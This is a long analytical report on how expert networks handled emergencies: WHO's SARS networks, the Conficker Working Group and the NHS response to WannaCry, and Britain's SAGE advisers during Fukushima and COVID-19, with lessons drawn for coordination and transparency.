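Finding a virus in patients does not prove that it made them ill, and Canadian scientists were still finding metapneumovirus in some SARS patients. The network relied on Koch's postulates, the classical test of whether a microbe causes a disease, which requires among other things that the microbe produce the disease in a healthy host. Scientists in the Netherlands infected monkeys with the coronavirus, metapneumovirus, or both in succession. The coronavirus alone produced the full disease. Metapneumovirus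 alone caused only a mild runny nose, and adding it to the coronavirus did not make the monkeys sicker.

MIT Technology Review's *Thinking like a Virus* (2003) contrasts the less than two weeks needed to find the SARS virus with almost three years for HIV. It credits the network, but also better technology and a virus that was easier to find. Hong Kong University had patients nearby and might well have found the virus by itself. The network probably made more difference after the discovery. Other laboratories independently supported the claim within days, when replication would normally have taken months, and the members dropped a plausible but mistaken explanation before health authorities had relied on it.

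### Clinicians and epidemiologists

On 17 March WHO also set up networks for doctors treating SARS and for epidemiologists tracing its spread. Eighty clinicians from 13 countries compared patients and found that perhaps 10 per cent got worse, usually around the seventh day, and needed mechanical help to breathe. The disease seemed more severe in people over 40. No treatment had shown particular benefit. These observations could help a hospital estimate how many ventilators it would need, even though nobody yet had a reliable test.

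The epidemiologists confirmed that the disease spread mainly from person to person and refined the case definition. They also shared clues between outbreaks. In early April, investigators in Hong Kong suspected that a sewage system might explain a cluster in a housing estate, and they shared the details with colleagues facing a puzzling cluster in a Singapore hospital.

### The decisions that followed

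WHO's case definition of 15 March required a temperature above 38°C, a respiratory symptom such as a cough, and either close contact with a patient or recent travel to an affected area. It required no laboratory finding, so a nurse could apply it at a hospital door. WHO reported that all countries with imported cases, apart from provinces in China, then prevented further spread or kept it very low. Many hospital staff told WHO that its alert had helped them recognise cases quickly. WHO was assessing its own work, but it acknowledged that preparations after the 2001 anthrax letters might explain why the United States did well.

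WHO tightened its travel advice as epidemiologists learned more. On 15 March it recommended no change in travel patterns. By 27 March it knew that people sitting near sick passengers on aeroplanes had fallen ill, so it asked affected areas to screen departing travellers. On 30 March Hong Kong officials announced that 213 residents of the Amoy Gardens housing estate probably had SARS, which suggested that people could catch it outside hospitals. Nine travellers had left Hong Kong for Singapore, Beijing and Taiwan while ill or incubating the disease. On 2 April WHO advised people to postpone all but essential travel to Hong Kong. It included Guangdong as a precaution, because it did not yet know how the disease was spreading there.

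Heymann gave these reasons to the Senate, and they did not include the identity of the virus. The laboratories' work led to three diagnostic tests by early April, but all had serious limits. One detected antibodies reliably only from about day 20 of the illness. Another worked from day 10 but was slow. The third, PCR, could find the virus early but missed many infected people. Doctors could use the tests to confirm SARS, but could not safely send someone home after a negative result.

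Hospitals therefore continued to use patients' symptoms and history to decide whom to isolate. The Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), a summary of an American workshop, concludes that containment depended on isolating people who fitted the case definition and on tracing and quarantining their contacts. The virologists gave drug and vaccine researchers a target and ended a dispute about the cause that could have misdirected treatment. But epidemiologists and clinicians contributed more to the decisions that stopped the outbreak, and their work has received less attention.

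### The missing months in Guangdong

The first known case had occurred in Guangdong on 16 November 2002. Heymann and Rodier (2004), in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*, describe how close WHO came to discovering the outbreak that winter. In late November the Canadian search program and an American surveillance system both picked up reports of influenza in China. WHO asked the Chinese authorities about them on 5 and 11 December. On 12 December the authorities replied in detail that laboratories had examined 23 influenza viruses, all but one of them the ordinary type B, and that the number of cases was normal for the season.

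WHO found the reply reassuring. Later investigation suggested that influenza and SARS had been spreading in Guangdong at the same time, so the reply may have been accurate about influenza. Other surveillance networks carried several reports of unusual pneumonia in China between November and January, but according to the Institute of Medicine, nobody combined them.

On 10 February, news of the outbreak appeared on ProMED-mail, an unofficial e-mail network for disease reports (*Early inklings about SARS*, 2003). The next day, China's health ministry told WHO of 305 cases and five deaths. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, a review written ten years later, puts the delay at three months and attributes it to weak field investigation and laboratory testing as well as a lack of openness. Ten days after the ministry's report, the doctor from Guangdong checked into the Hong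 Kong hotel.

WHO issued its first alert 12 days after Urbani examined his patient, 29 days after China's official report and almost four months after the first known case.

China joined the three networks on 28 March, just after raising its count for Guangdong to 792 cases and 31 deaths. Even then, scientists could not always report what they knew. Enserink (2003) found that researchers at a military academy in Beijing had been the first to isolate the virus but had not publicised it, because the official Chinese position was that a bacterium, *Chlamydia*, caused the disease.

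WHO could not demand the missing information, because the international rules then in force required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. On 16 April WHO's team in Beijing publicly expressed concern about inadequate reporting and estimated that the city might have 200 cases, while the official figure was 37. Four days later the government disclosed 339 more cases and removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. The timing suggests that public criticism had some effect, although Chinese leaders may have had their own reasons.

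The laboratories could identify the virus even though China was sharing little information, because infected travellers had carried it abroad, where other scientists could take their own samples. Outsiders would have no similar way to obtain an AI developer's logs.

### After the outbreak

In 2005 governments approved new International Health Regulations, which require them to notify WHO of any event that may become an international public health emergency, though WHO still cannot compel them to comply. WHO also opened a $5 million operations room from which it could connect scientists by audio or video at short notice, according to UN News' *WHO launches centre for virtual information exchange to head off pandemics*.

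Cooperation was harder to sustain after the emergency. Enserink and Normile (2003) reported that the search for the virus's origin had made no progress in five months, and blamed China's research policy, the difficulties of international collaboration and a shortage of staff at WHO. WHO now coordinates at least 15 laboratory networks. Third World Network, an advocacy group, questions whether their terms for sharing respect national and international rules under which countries that supply virus samples should share in the benefits.

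## Computer security networks: Conficker and WannaCry

In 2009 some 300 people, many of them volunteers, worked to stop the creator of a computer worm called Conficker from sending commands to millions of infected computers. Governments played little part. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals across England, although Britain had recently set up a national centre to deal with such attacks. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw before each attack began, so specialists knew early on how to protect computers but had trouble reaching the people who ran them.

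Computer security already had a formal network of experts. After a worm disabled thousands of machines on the early internet in 1988, the US Defense Department's research agency funded a response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Governments, companies and universities have since founded hundreds of computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which take reports of attacks, analyse them and warn others. Since 1990 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) has helped these teams find and trust one another. To join, a team needs existing members to sponsor it. Alongside this network, engineers ran private mailing lists for people they had vetted themselves, and the response to Conficker grew out of those lists.

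### How Conficker received its instructions

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone having to open a file. On 23 October 2008 Microsoft issued an emergency patch for a flaw in Windows that would let a worm spread. Conficker appeared four weeks later. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that on 20 November about 3,000 infected computers an hour were trying to break into a monitoring system run by the research institute SRI, only slightly more than usual, and that by nine the next morning the figure had risen to 115,000 an hour.

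The worm did little visible damage at first. It joined the infected machines into a botnet, a group of computers that one person can control remotely, and then waited for instructions. Specialists worried because they did not know what those instructions would be. Someone controlling several million computers could send spam, steal money or try to overwhelm important parts of the internet.

Older botnets received commands from a few dozen fixed web addresses, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker used a formula to generate a new list of 250 addresses every day, and infected machines tried the list every three hours. Conficker's author could run the same formula, register one of the addresses and leave new software there for the machines to download. Encryption prevented anyone else from using the addresses to control the machines.

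Researchers took the program apart and recovered the formula, so they could calculate the lists in advance. But they had to secure every address on each day's list, while the author needed only one. The author also kept changing the program:

| Version | First detected | Addresses generated per day | Address endings used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 (.com, .net, .org, .info, .biz) |
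| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 (adding .cn, .ws and .cc) |
| C | Late February 2009 | 50,000, starting on 1 April | At least 110, mostly national |

Each ending has a registry, the organisation that keeps the master list of addresses with that ending and can block any of them. Three companies ran the registries for the five endings that version A used. For version C, the defenders needed help from registries in more than 100 countries.

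### Ten weeks to organise

Some researchers began by buying the addresses one at a time, but they had reason to doubt that they could keep this up. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye had used the same method against another botnet, Srizbi. FireEye could not afford to continue for more than about two weeks, and the criminals regained control.

In late January 2009 T.J. Campana of Microsoft contacted Rodney Joffe of Neustar, the company that ran .biz. Joffe asked ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's address system, to waive its registration fees. ICANN agreed, though it had never received such a request. On 28 January the Shadowserver Foundation, a volunteer security organisation, opened a mailing list for the effort. A conference on threats to the address system, held in Atlanta on 3–4 February, happened to bring together ICANN's managers, the three registry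 companies, Microsoft, several researchers and an FBI agent. The people who discussed Conficker there became the core of the Conficker Working Group. When Microsoft announced the group on 12 February, its members had already registered every address the worm would try over the next ten days.

Within days of the first infections, Microsoft urged customers to patch their machines. The joint effort to block the addresses took about ten weeks to begin, and companies and ICANN, rather than officials, made the decisions that allowed it. Its speed depended on people knowing one another. Many of the core members already did, and one estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the names would also appear on lists for other such efforts. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, a set of slides from 2009, describes trust as critical to the work.

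Relying on acquaintances also left useful people out. On 4 February SRI published an analysis of the worm's first two versions. The group circulated the analysis widely, but nobody from SRI was yet a member. A researcher who joined more than a month after the group formed told The Rendon Group that nobody had invited him earlier.

The members shared addresses to block, analyses of the code, and data from "sinkholes". A sinkhole is a server that defenders put at an address the worm will contact. Every infected machine that contacts it reveals its network address, so the defenders can estimate how far the worm has spread and whose computers it has reached. A company could use this data to sell cleaning services, and a criminal could use it to choose victims. The group therefore stored the data under access agreements at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which competing firms accepted as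 neutral.

The group also needed China to block addresses ending in .cn. Members expected difficulty and made the request carefully, but the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday. The Chinese authorities kept their own sinkhole data, and later attempts to exchange data between China and the United States caused friction within the group. Blocking the addresses may have been easier to agree on than exchanging data because it served both countries and required neither to reveal anything.

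### Fifty thousand addresses a day

Version C multiplied the number of addresses by 200, to 50,000. Each infected machine would try only 500 of them a day, so if it chose them at random, an address the defenders missed would reach about one machine in a hundred each day. The author could compensate by registering more addresses. The group had less than three weeks to bring in the national registries before 1 April.

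ICANN had never tried to contact all the registries in an emergency, and used whatever contact names it had. The group prepared a short briefing that explained the threat, why registries had to act together, and what each would have to do. A registry manager could act on it without first becoming an expert on the worm. Still, some registries replied that they had to check national law or needed a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority eventually cooperated.

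In March the group failed to register two or three addresses on its lists, and machines with the older versions collected version C from them. According to The Rendon Group, nearly a million computers received the new version in all. The lists also sometimes included an address that belonged to a legitimate business. Southwest Airlines owned one that infected machines were due to contact on 13 March, which could have slowed or crashed the airline's website. After a security firm published a warning, the airline redirected the address to one of the group's sinkholes.

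In other cases members had to research who owned an address, and they asked registries to take it down if they could not confirm that the site was legitimate. They sometimes made mistakes, though The Rendon Group found few complaints and reported that owners apparently got their sites back promptly. The volunteers were effectively deciding which websites stayed online, and no regulator supervised them.

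On 1 April the group blocked all the addresses and nothing happened, as its members had told reporters to expect. A week later the author distributed another version without using the web addresses, because computers with version C could pass software directly to each other. The new version installed programs for sending spam and selling fake antivirus software, then removed itself on 3 May.

### Infected machines and the limits of blocking

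The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group, and all but one thought it had succeeded, at least with qualifications, in keeping the worm's author from using the botnet for a major attack. The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. The author rewrote the worm after the working group began its work, so the blocking was evidently a nuisance. But the author could get around it through direct connections between machines, and used them only for a fairly ordinary fraud. Perhaps the publicity deterred the author, or perhaps the author never planned anything worse. The study also relied on the members' own accounts, and they reviewed the draft.

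The group failed to clean the infected machines, and one member called this part of the work an "absolute failure". A year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million computers still carried version A or B. The owners had to install the patch and remove the worm, but many did not know they had it, and some used pirated copies of Windows and avoided Microsoft's updates. Internet service providers could have told customers that their machines were infected, but the group contacted providers through personal acquaintances and never systematically. It also had no money for cleaning and no authority to order it. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an online archive of the group's papers, still warns network operators that a Conficker infection means very old systems are running and other malicious activity is likely.

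The blocking had to continue as long as those machines remained infected. Members who had expected a short campaign were still registering addresses a year later, many while also working full-time jobs. Some national registries said they would no longer help to block version C. One member said Zeus, another piece of criminal software, had grown partly because "we were all working on Conficker". Several members thought two or three paid staff would have helped with the daily checks.

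### Government on the mailing list

Researchers told contacts at the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department and intelligence agencies about Conficker, usually without coordinating with one another. But members of US-CERT, the US government's own response team, joined the group's mailing list only in mid-March, almost four months after the worm appeared. Several countries' police forces also put people on the lists, but were unable or unwilling to contribute formally.

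Most members who commented on the subject complained that they gave the government information and got little back. One summed up the government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge," which was too harsh, since the government had funded the SRI research that the working group depended on. Still, The Rendon Group also concluded that the government had participated little, and it recommended an official procedure for experts to raise an alert. Different departments had heard about the worm from different acquaintances, and may have formed inconsistent pictures of it.

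Members also objected that officials had copied their research into classified briefings without naming them. They wanted the credit, but they also worried that an official who read the same analysis in a government document might take it for independent confirmation. This mattered because the first analyses of the worm were hurried and needed checking. By contrast, when the SARS laboratories confirmed a result, everyone on the call knew who had done which test.

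The members disagreed about what government should have done instead. Some wanted money for staff and better tools for working together. Others thought American leadership would have politicized cooperation with foreign registries. They agreed more about the need for arrests, which only the police could make and some members considered the only permanent solution. Nobody had publicly identified the worm's author by the time the study appeared.

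In May 2009 President Obama cited the "disorganized response to Conficker" in a speech about his government's weaknesses in computer security. He said no single official was in charge of computer security. By then the worm had also exposed a weakness in hospitals that would later matter in Britain. It had infected computers connected to hospital equipment, and some were reinfected from USB sticks after technicians had cleaned them.

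### One day in May 2017

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts the files on a computer and demands payment to unlock them. It also spread by itself between unpatched Windows machines. On Friday 12 May 2017 it reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It was not aimed at Britain's National Health Service (NHS), but the NHS was among the organisations it hit hardest. Britain's public spending auditor examined the consequences for the NHS in England in the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which gives this chronology:

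| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March and 28 April | NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, asks hospitals to install Microsoft's patch |
| 12 May, late morning | The first hospitals report problems |
| 1.06 pm | The news reaches the emergency team at NHS England, the body that manages major incidents in the health service |
| 4 pm | NHS England declares a national major incident |
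| 6.45 pm | NHS England takes charge of the response |
| Evening | A researcher stops WannaCry from locking more devices |
| 14 May, evening | 44 per cent of family doctors' practices have installed the patch |
| 16 May | Two hospitals are still sending emergency patients elsewhere |
| 19 May, 5.30 pm | NHS England ends the incident |

NHS England took almost three hours after it first heard of the attack to declare a major incident, and nearly three more to settle who was in charge. That was fast compared with the response to Conficker, but WannaCry was already locking hospital computers. The warning of 17 March had come eight weeks before the attack.

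### The technical fix

The researcher was Marcus Hutchins, whom Wilkinson and colleagues describe as independent. Before encrypting a computer's files, each copy of WannaCry tried to reach a web address that had no website, and it stopped if it got an answer. Hutchins bought the address and put a server there, so new copies got an answer. They could still enter a computer, but they did not encrypt its files.

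Members of the Conficker group had spent months registering addresses so that the worm's author could not use them. Hutchins had to register only one, and he needed no special approval from a registry or government. He could act because anyone with an infected computer had a copy of WannaCry to study.

Hutchins's intervention limited the damage considerably. NHS England believes that hospitals in the north, the Midlands and the east were hit hardest partly because WannaCry reached them earlier in the day. Between 15 May and mid-September, NHS England and NHS Digital found 92 more NHS organisations whose systems had tried to contact the address. Some may have belonged to security staff investigating the attack, but others had probably caught WannaCry after he had made it harmless.

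He could not unlock computers that WannaCry had already encrypted or repair the flaw that had let it in. Microsoft had published the patch for newer versions of Windows in March, and immediately after the attack it issued one for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting. Other suppliers had to help install the patches. The companies that maintained family doctors' computers did so over the weekend, but some scanners had Windows XP built in, and hospitals could not update these themselves. NHS England and NHS Digital reported that the manufacturers often gave poor support.

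The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, but it also publishes security advice for the public and leads the national response to major attacks, with support from the National Crime Agency. Wilkinson and colleagues report that private companies led the initial response to WannaCry in coordination with the centre. They say the centre was able to play this part, despite being so new, because of its technical reputation. They do not name the companies or describe their exchanges with the centre.

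In principle, hospitals had the connection to government that the Conficker volunteers had lacked. A hospital could report an attack to NHS Digital, which would notify the NCSC and work with it on the response. Practical advice for hospitals had to come back through the health service's national bodies.

### The advice that reached hospitals

WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that ran hospitals and other services in the English NHS. It locked staff out of their devices at 34 trusts. The other 46 reported disruption but no infection, though the National Audit Office found a few infected devices at some of them. WannaCry also infected 603 other organisations, mostly family doctors' practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,000. At least 139 patients lost appointments for urgent investigation of possible cancer. Five trusts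 had to send some emergency patients to other hospitals. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients.

The Department of Health had a plan that set out what national and local organisations should do in a cyber attack, but it had never tested the plan locally. When WannaCry struck, people did not know whom to call. Some rang NHS England, some NHS Digital and some the police. It was also unclear who should lead, because the department was responsible for cyber security and NHS England for major incidents, and someone had to decide which kind of event this was. A rehearsal would probably have exposed that problem.

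With no early advice from national bodies, some trusts that had escaped infection switched off their e-mail and other systems as a precaution. This was reasonable, since managers did not know how WannaCry spread or whether their machines were vulnerable. But staff then had to use pen and paper, and the trusts could no longer receive e-mails from the national bodies. Two days later, NHS England and NHS Digital wrote to all trusts advising them not to pay the ransom, and some of those messages did not arrive either.

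Lack of advice caused only some of the disruption at the 46 trusts. Some trusts could not see patients' records or test results because they shared systems with an infected trust. The National Audit Office does not say how many trusts were disrupted for each reason, so nobody can calculate how many cancellations prompt advice would have prevented.

People improvised other ways to communicate. NHS Improvement, which oversaw the trusts, telephoned their chief executives. Staff used WhatsApp on their own phones, and both trusts and national bodies told the auditors that it worked well.

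Wilkinson and colleagues use WannaCry as an example of informal ties speeding up a response, and call the exchange of information agile and effective. They cite the National Audit Office for this, but its favourable comment was about WhatsApp, which staff used after official channels failed. They rely on an interview for the role of contacts between public bodies and companies, and say only that these contacts might have made the response faster. The auditors looked only at the NHS in England, so their report cannot show how quickly security firms and the NCSC informed each other.

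The specialists may well have shared what they knew within hours, but a hospital manager deciding whether to switch off e-mail could still have heard nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves quote the finding that advice came too late for some trusts. Informal contacts probably could not have solved this problem, because they connect people who already know each other, and nobody has a duty to include a hospital that has been left out. To warn 236 trusts, someone needed a complete and current list of contacts, a way to reach them without e-mail, and the authority to tell them what to do.

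The warnings reached hospitals well before the attack but had too little effect. All the infected NHS organisations were running Windows systems that lacked the patch or were too old to get one. NHS Digital could advise trusts but not compel them to act, and the department had no formal means of checking whether they had followed the advice. By the day of the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts that agreed to it, and none passed.

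### Changes in policy

The first change came on the day of the attack, when NHS England and NHS Digital told trusts to confirm by midnight that they had either installed the patch or dealt with the infection. This check had been missing since March. Later, NHS England and NHS Improvement asked every trust's board to make sure the trust had acted on all 39 security alerts issued between March and May.

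In July 2017 the Department of Health told local bodies to replace unsupported software by April 2018, or at least to manage the risk actively. That decision is harder to credit to WannaCry, because the department was replying to two reviews that had warned it about cyber attacks a year earlier, and it already had work under way. Another ransomware attack had forced one trust to cancel 2,800 appointments in October 2016. But the department had not formally replied to the reviews when WannaCry struck, so the attack may have hurried a decision that experts had long recommended.

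Wilkinson and colleagues say WannaCry led to wider reforms in Britain, where the government centralised its response to cyber crises and brought cyber risks into its main emergency unit. Internationally, the attack led to little new governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. Governments later attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea, and Wilkinson and colleagues think the damage to hospitals helped clarify that states should not attack health care.

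Conficker's legacy was smaller but more international. ICANN created a formal procedure for waiving fees when a registry is dealing with an attack on the address system. It also began work on naming a security contact for every national registry, so that it would not have to search for contacts in the next emergency. ICANN (2010) reviewed nearly a year of the containment effort, also to prepare for future attacks.

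## British scientific advisers at Fukushima and in COVID-19

Since 2009, British ministers have been able to call on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel of experts that the government assembles anew for each national emergency. Hospital managers had nobody to ask during WannaCry when they had to decide whether to switch off their e-mail. In March 2011, SAGE advised ministers on whether the damaged nuclear plant at Fukushima endangered Britons in Tokyo. From January 2020 it advised them on COVID-19, and a public inquiry has since questioned many of the people involved. The experts had a similar route to ministers in both emergencies but had to answer very different questions.

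### How SAGE works

Ministers and officials manage major emergencies through meetings called COBR, after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. COBR activates SAGE, which the Government Chief Scientific Adviser chairs, according to the UK government. The adviser can also call a precautionary SAGE meeting before COBR has met. SAGE normally meets ahead of COBR, and the adviser then represents it there, according to the UK government's *The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* (2020). One person therefore has to explain the specialists' conclusions to decision-makers in plain language.

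SAGE has no standing members. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, notes that officials keep lists of leading experts for different types of crisis. Under the guidelines, they should start with members of the more than 70 existing advisory committees and avoid relying too much on particular people. In a health emergency, the Chief Medical Officer for England usually also suggests medical experts. Expert participants debate the evidence, while observers from government departments listen and report back.

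SAGE can also set up sub-groups. During COVID-19 it relied heavily on SPI-M-O for modelling epidemics and SPI-B for behavioural science. More than 350 scientists contributed over two years, and SAGE met 105 times, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making during the pandemic. Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the Inquiry.

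SAGE gives its written advice as minutes that set out a consensus view on scientific matters only. The government had used SAGE nine times by 2020, mostly for short emergencies, according to the Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis* (2020). In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023* (2023), Stuart Wainwright, former director of the office that supports SAGE, mentions AI as an example of the subjects on which the office might advise the centre of government.

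### Did Britons need to leave Tokyo?

The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down when the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, but the tsunami cut off the power that operators needed to cool them. COBR met, and Sir John Beddington, then chief scientific adviser, assembled SAGE. In BCCJ Acumen's *BCCJ Event June 2011* (2011), a report of a talk he gave in Japan, he recalls that the prime minister asked him what advice to give British nationals and embassy staff. He called the question fairly straightforward, although he had "almost no information" to answer it with. In his slides for another talk, published by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2011), he asked more bluntly whether the UK should evacuate its nationals.

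Participants in one SAGE meeting about Fukushima had to give COBR two scenarios for people in the Tokyo area, a most likely case and a reasonable worst case. Officials from the Cabinet Office and the safety regulator attended, and the National Nuclear Laboratory, the weather service and the national radiation monitoring network joined by telephone. Somebody later copied the minutes to a mailing list on system safety, under the heading *JB's advice about Fukushima*.

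British emergency planners routinely use a reasonable worst case, which is the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. ADMLC (2014), a committee on modelling airborne releases, ran an exercise for SAGE and found that the group expected to develop such a scenario and work from it. This approach helped at Fukushima because the advisers did not need to know exactly what was happening inside the reactors. They could assume a very bad accident and work out how far away it would hurt people.

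The British advisers assumed that one reactor melted down completely and then exploded. Atkinson (2011), in *Fairly objective well-informed commentary on the nuclear reactors*, recorded this assumption after listening to Beddington at the British embassy. The advisers then estimated how high the explosion would throw radioactive material, since material that rises higher can travel further. Beddington put the height at about 500 metres, according to World Nuclear News' *UK advisor reassures on contamination fears*. At Chernobyl, the cloud had reached 30,000 feet (about 9,000 metres) and the release had lasted a long time. The advisers expected health problems only within 30 kilometres of the plant, even if strong winds blew the release towards Tokyo, more than 200 kilometres away.

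Beddington gave this answer to Britons in Japan on 15 March, four days after the earthquake. He and several nuclear experts spoke to the embassy by conference call, and Atkinson posted his notes online that evening. The UK government's *Japanese earthquake update* also reported a briefing at which Beddington endorsed the Japanese authorities' advice to evacuate everyone within 20 kilometres and keep people indoors between 20 and 30. Listeners heard his assumptions as well as his conclusions, so they could judge whether later news from the plant had made the estimate out of date.

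Wright (2011) reports in *British ministers 'spooked' by chief scientific advisor*, an article for The Independent, that Beddington briefed the Cabinet on the worst case that same Tuesday. Less than 24 hours later, according to Wright, conditions at the plant were worse than Beddington's most pessimistic private forecast, and this significantly delayed the advice to leave Tokyo. On 17 March, the Foreign Office advised Britons in Tokyo and further north to consider leaving.

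Beddington explained the change on another embassy call the next day. According to *18 March, 1600hrs, British Embassy Briefing*, notes published by the Tokyo labour union Tozen, he said the advisers had worried mainly about meltdowns at the start of the week but were now also concerned about the ponds that held the plant's used fuel. The original scenario, as Atkinson recorded it, covered a reactor but not the ponds, so ministers may have had some reason to feel misinformed.

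However, the advisers did not change their view of the radiation risk in Tokyo. The Foreign Office notice, quoted on the BBC's medical blog (BBC, 2011), listed possible disruption to supplies, transport and power among the reasons for leaving. It also repeated Beddington's advice that people outside the exclusion zone had no real health problem to worry about. The two statements were compatible, because food shortages and stopped trains could make Tokyo hard to live in even if it was safe from radiation, but a worried reader could find them contradictory.

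### From the first meeting to the lockdown

Sir Patrick Vallance, Beddington's successor but one, called a precautionary SAGE meeting on COVID-19 on 22 January 2020 and co-chaired it with Sir Christopher Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer. The lockdown began 61 days later. The table combines Hallett's account with the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*.

| Date in 2020 | Scientific advice | Government action |
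|---|---|---|
| 22 January | SAGE holds its first, precautionary meeting | |
| 11 February | Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland receive invitations to every meeting from now on | |
| 28 February | Whitty speaks to the prime minister, Boris Johnson | Johnson sees that many decisions will turn on moral and political dilemmas |
| Early March | Modellers do little detailed work on lockdown | The UK government tries to slow the spread of the virus |
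| 13 March | Evidence now shows several times more cases than earlier estimates, and a risk that hospitals will be overwhelmed | |
| 16 March | | The government advises self-isolation, household quarantine and social distancing |
| 20 March | | The government publishes the first SAGE papers |
| 23 March | | A mandatory lockdown begins |

Even within the United Kingdom, the advisers' contact list was wrong at first. Wales's invitation to the first meeting went to a chief scientific adviser whose job did not cover health, and he did not attend. His colleague responsible for health had pointed out the problem the previous August. Northern Ireland received no invitation.

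The Inquiry found that all four UK governments underestimated the threat. They had too few tests to see how far the virus had spread, and the health department gave misleading assurances about how well prepared the country was. But ministers had received clear advice that up to 80 per cent of the population could catch the virus in the reasonable worst case (Ireland, 2025, *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes*). Hallett called February a "lost month". In its last week, ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland were still discussing the virus under "any other business" (The Week, *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*).

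The advisers were partly responsible for the delay too. The Week notes that the Inquiry covered the advice ministers received up to 14 and 15 March under the heading "Flawed scientific advice". The modellers' work on lockdown had also started slowly.

### The Inquiry on scientific advice

The Inquiry concluded in its first report, in 2024, that the country had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. In the 2025 second report, Hallett judged that SAGE had worked well under intense pressure and did not need fundamental change. Most of her criticisms concern how officials chose the experts and used their work.

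Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of participants with SAGE's secretariat, and picked people with experience of earlier epidemics such as Ebola. Vallance admitted that they tended to appoint scientists who were already known, which somewhat reduced diversity. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, told the Inquiry that researchers from two London institutions dominated SPI-M-O, and that this made its advice less robust. The Conficker volunteers had also relied on acquaintances and left out useful people. Whitty warned that a group that included every possible interest would have less time to argue about the science. Hallett recommended a register of experts that anyone qualified could apply to join, so that organisers in a hurry would have more names to choose from. She regarded a mix of disciplines and dissenting voices as protection against groupthink.

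The scientists disagreed about the consensus minutes. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, said that leaving out minority views gave ministers too few options and could make the group look more united than it was. Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, then deputy chief medical officer, thought that presenting a prime minister with several conflicting opinions would be worse, because he would ask his chief advisers which to believe and end up relying on one person's judgement. Whitty added that he and Vallance described the range of opinion in their spoken briefings, but those helped only the people who attended or read a good summary.

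Hallett largely sided with the defenders. One participant estimated that reaching a consensus took at most two extra days, and she thought the result was worth the wait. But the minutes only occasionally stated how confident the scientists were, and Whitty agreed that they should have done so from the beginning. Hallett wants future minutes to give a level of confidence, explain the causes of any uncertainty, and offer ministers a range of options.

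#### What the scientists were asked

SAGE's remit did not include the economic effects of the virus or of a lockdown, and the government set up no equivalent group of economists. It relied on the Treasury, whose chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, told the Inquiry that there was no way to model the overall cost of a lockdown meaningfully. In September 2020 the Chancellor received a paper that described a short "circuit breaker" lockdown as catastrophic for the economy but did not analyse what would happen to the economy without one. Ministers therefore had detailed models of the loss of life but little more than warnings about the economic effects.

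Ministers and officials also asked poor questions. Some questions required more detail than the evidence could support, and others were so vague that the scientists had to ask what they meant. Departments often approached the sub-groups directly, sometimes with deadlines that were almost impossible to meet. Whitty thought that a single clearing house, in which senior scientists and policymakers sorted the requests, would have helped. The government introduced something similar that summer.

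More seriously, the scientists did not know what the government was trying to achieve or which measures it would refuse to consider. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he was not sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. The modellers were guessing at a judgement that belonged to ministers, and this delayed work that ministers would soon need.

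The scientists rarely learned what happened to their advice. Whitty and Vallance did not report the government's internal discussions back to SAGE. This protected the group from political pressure, but James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Without a reply, a sub-group could not tell whether ministers had rejected its advice, misunderstood it or never seen it.

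#### Forecasts and scenarios

Ministers often confused forecasts with scenarios. A forecast estimates what will happen, usually over the next week or so, while a scenario describes what could happen if the government took a particular course or did nothing. In autumn 2020 the government publicly used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown in England. When the figures did not come true, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for making bad predictions.

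A worst-case scenario is easier to use when its audience cannot affect the outcome. British ministers could do nothing about the reactors at Fukushima, so the scenario served only as an upper limit on the danger to Tokyo. In an epidemic, the purpose of publishing a worst case may be to persuade people to prevent it, and if they do, the scenario looks wrong.

Part of the difficulty was a lack of basic numeracy. In private notes from 2020, Vallance wrote that Johnson was "bamboozled" and found the difference between absolute and relative risk almost impossible to understand. Vallance did not think Johnson was unique, and several witnesses said other ministers struggled too. SPI-M-O wrote explanatory papers and lent two of its members to the Cabinet Office part-time. Hallett recommended that, at the start of an emergency, ministers and officials take a short course on scientific concepts and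 modelling.

#### Publishing the advice

The government customarily kept SAGE's minutes secret until an emergency was over. That mattered little in an emergency of a week or two, but during the pandemic people had to accept severe restrictions without seeing the evidence for them. Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser, convened a rival group called Independent SAGE in the spring of 2020. Susan Michie, a behavioural scientist at University College London, told the Inquiry that SAGE's initial secrecy was the main reason for forming the group.

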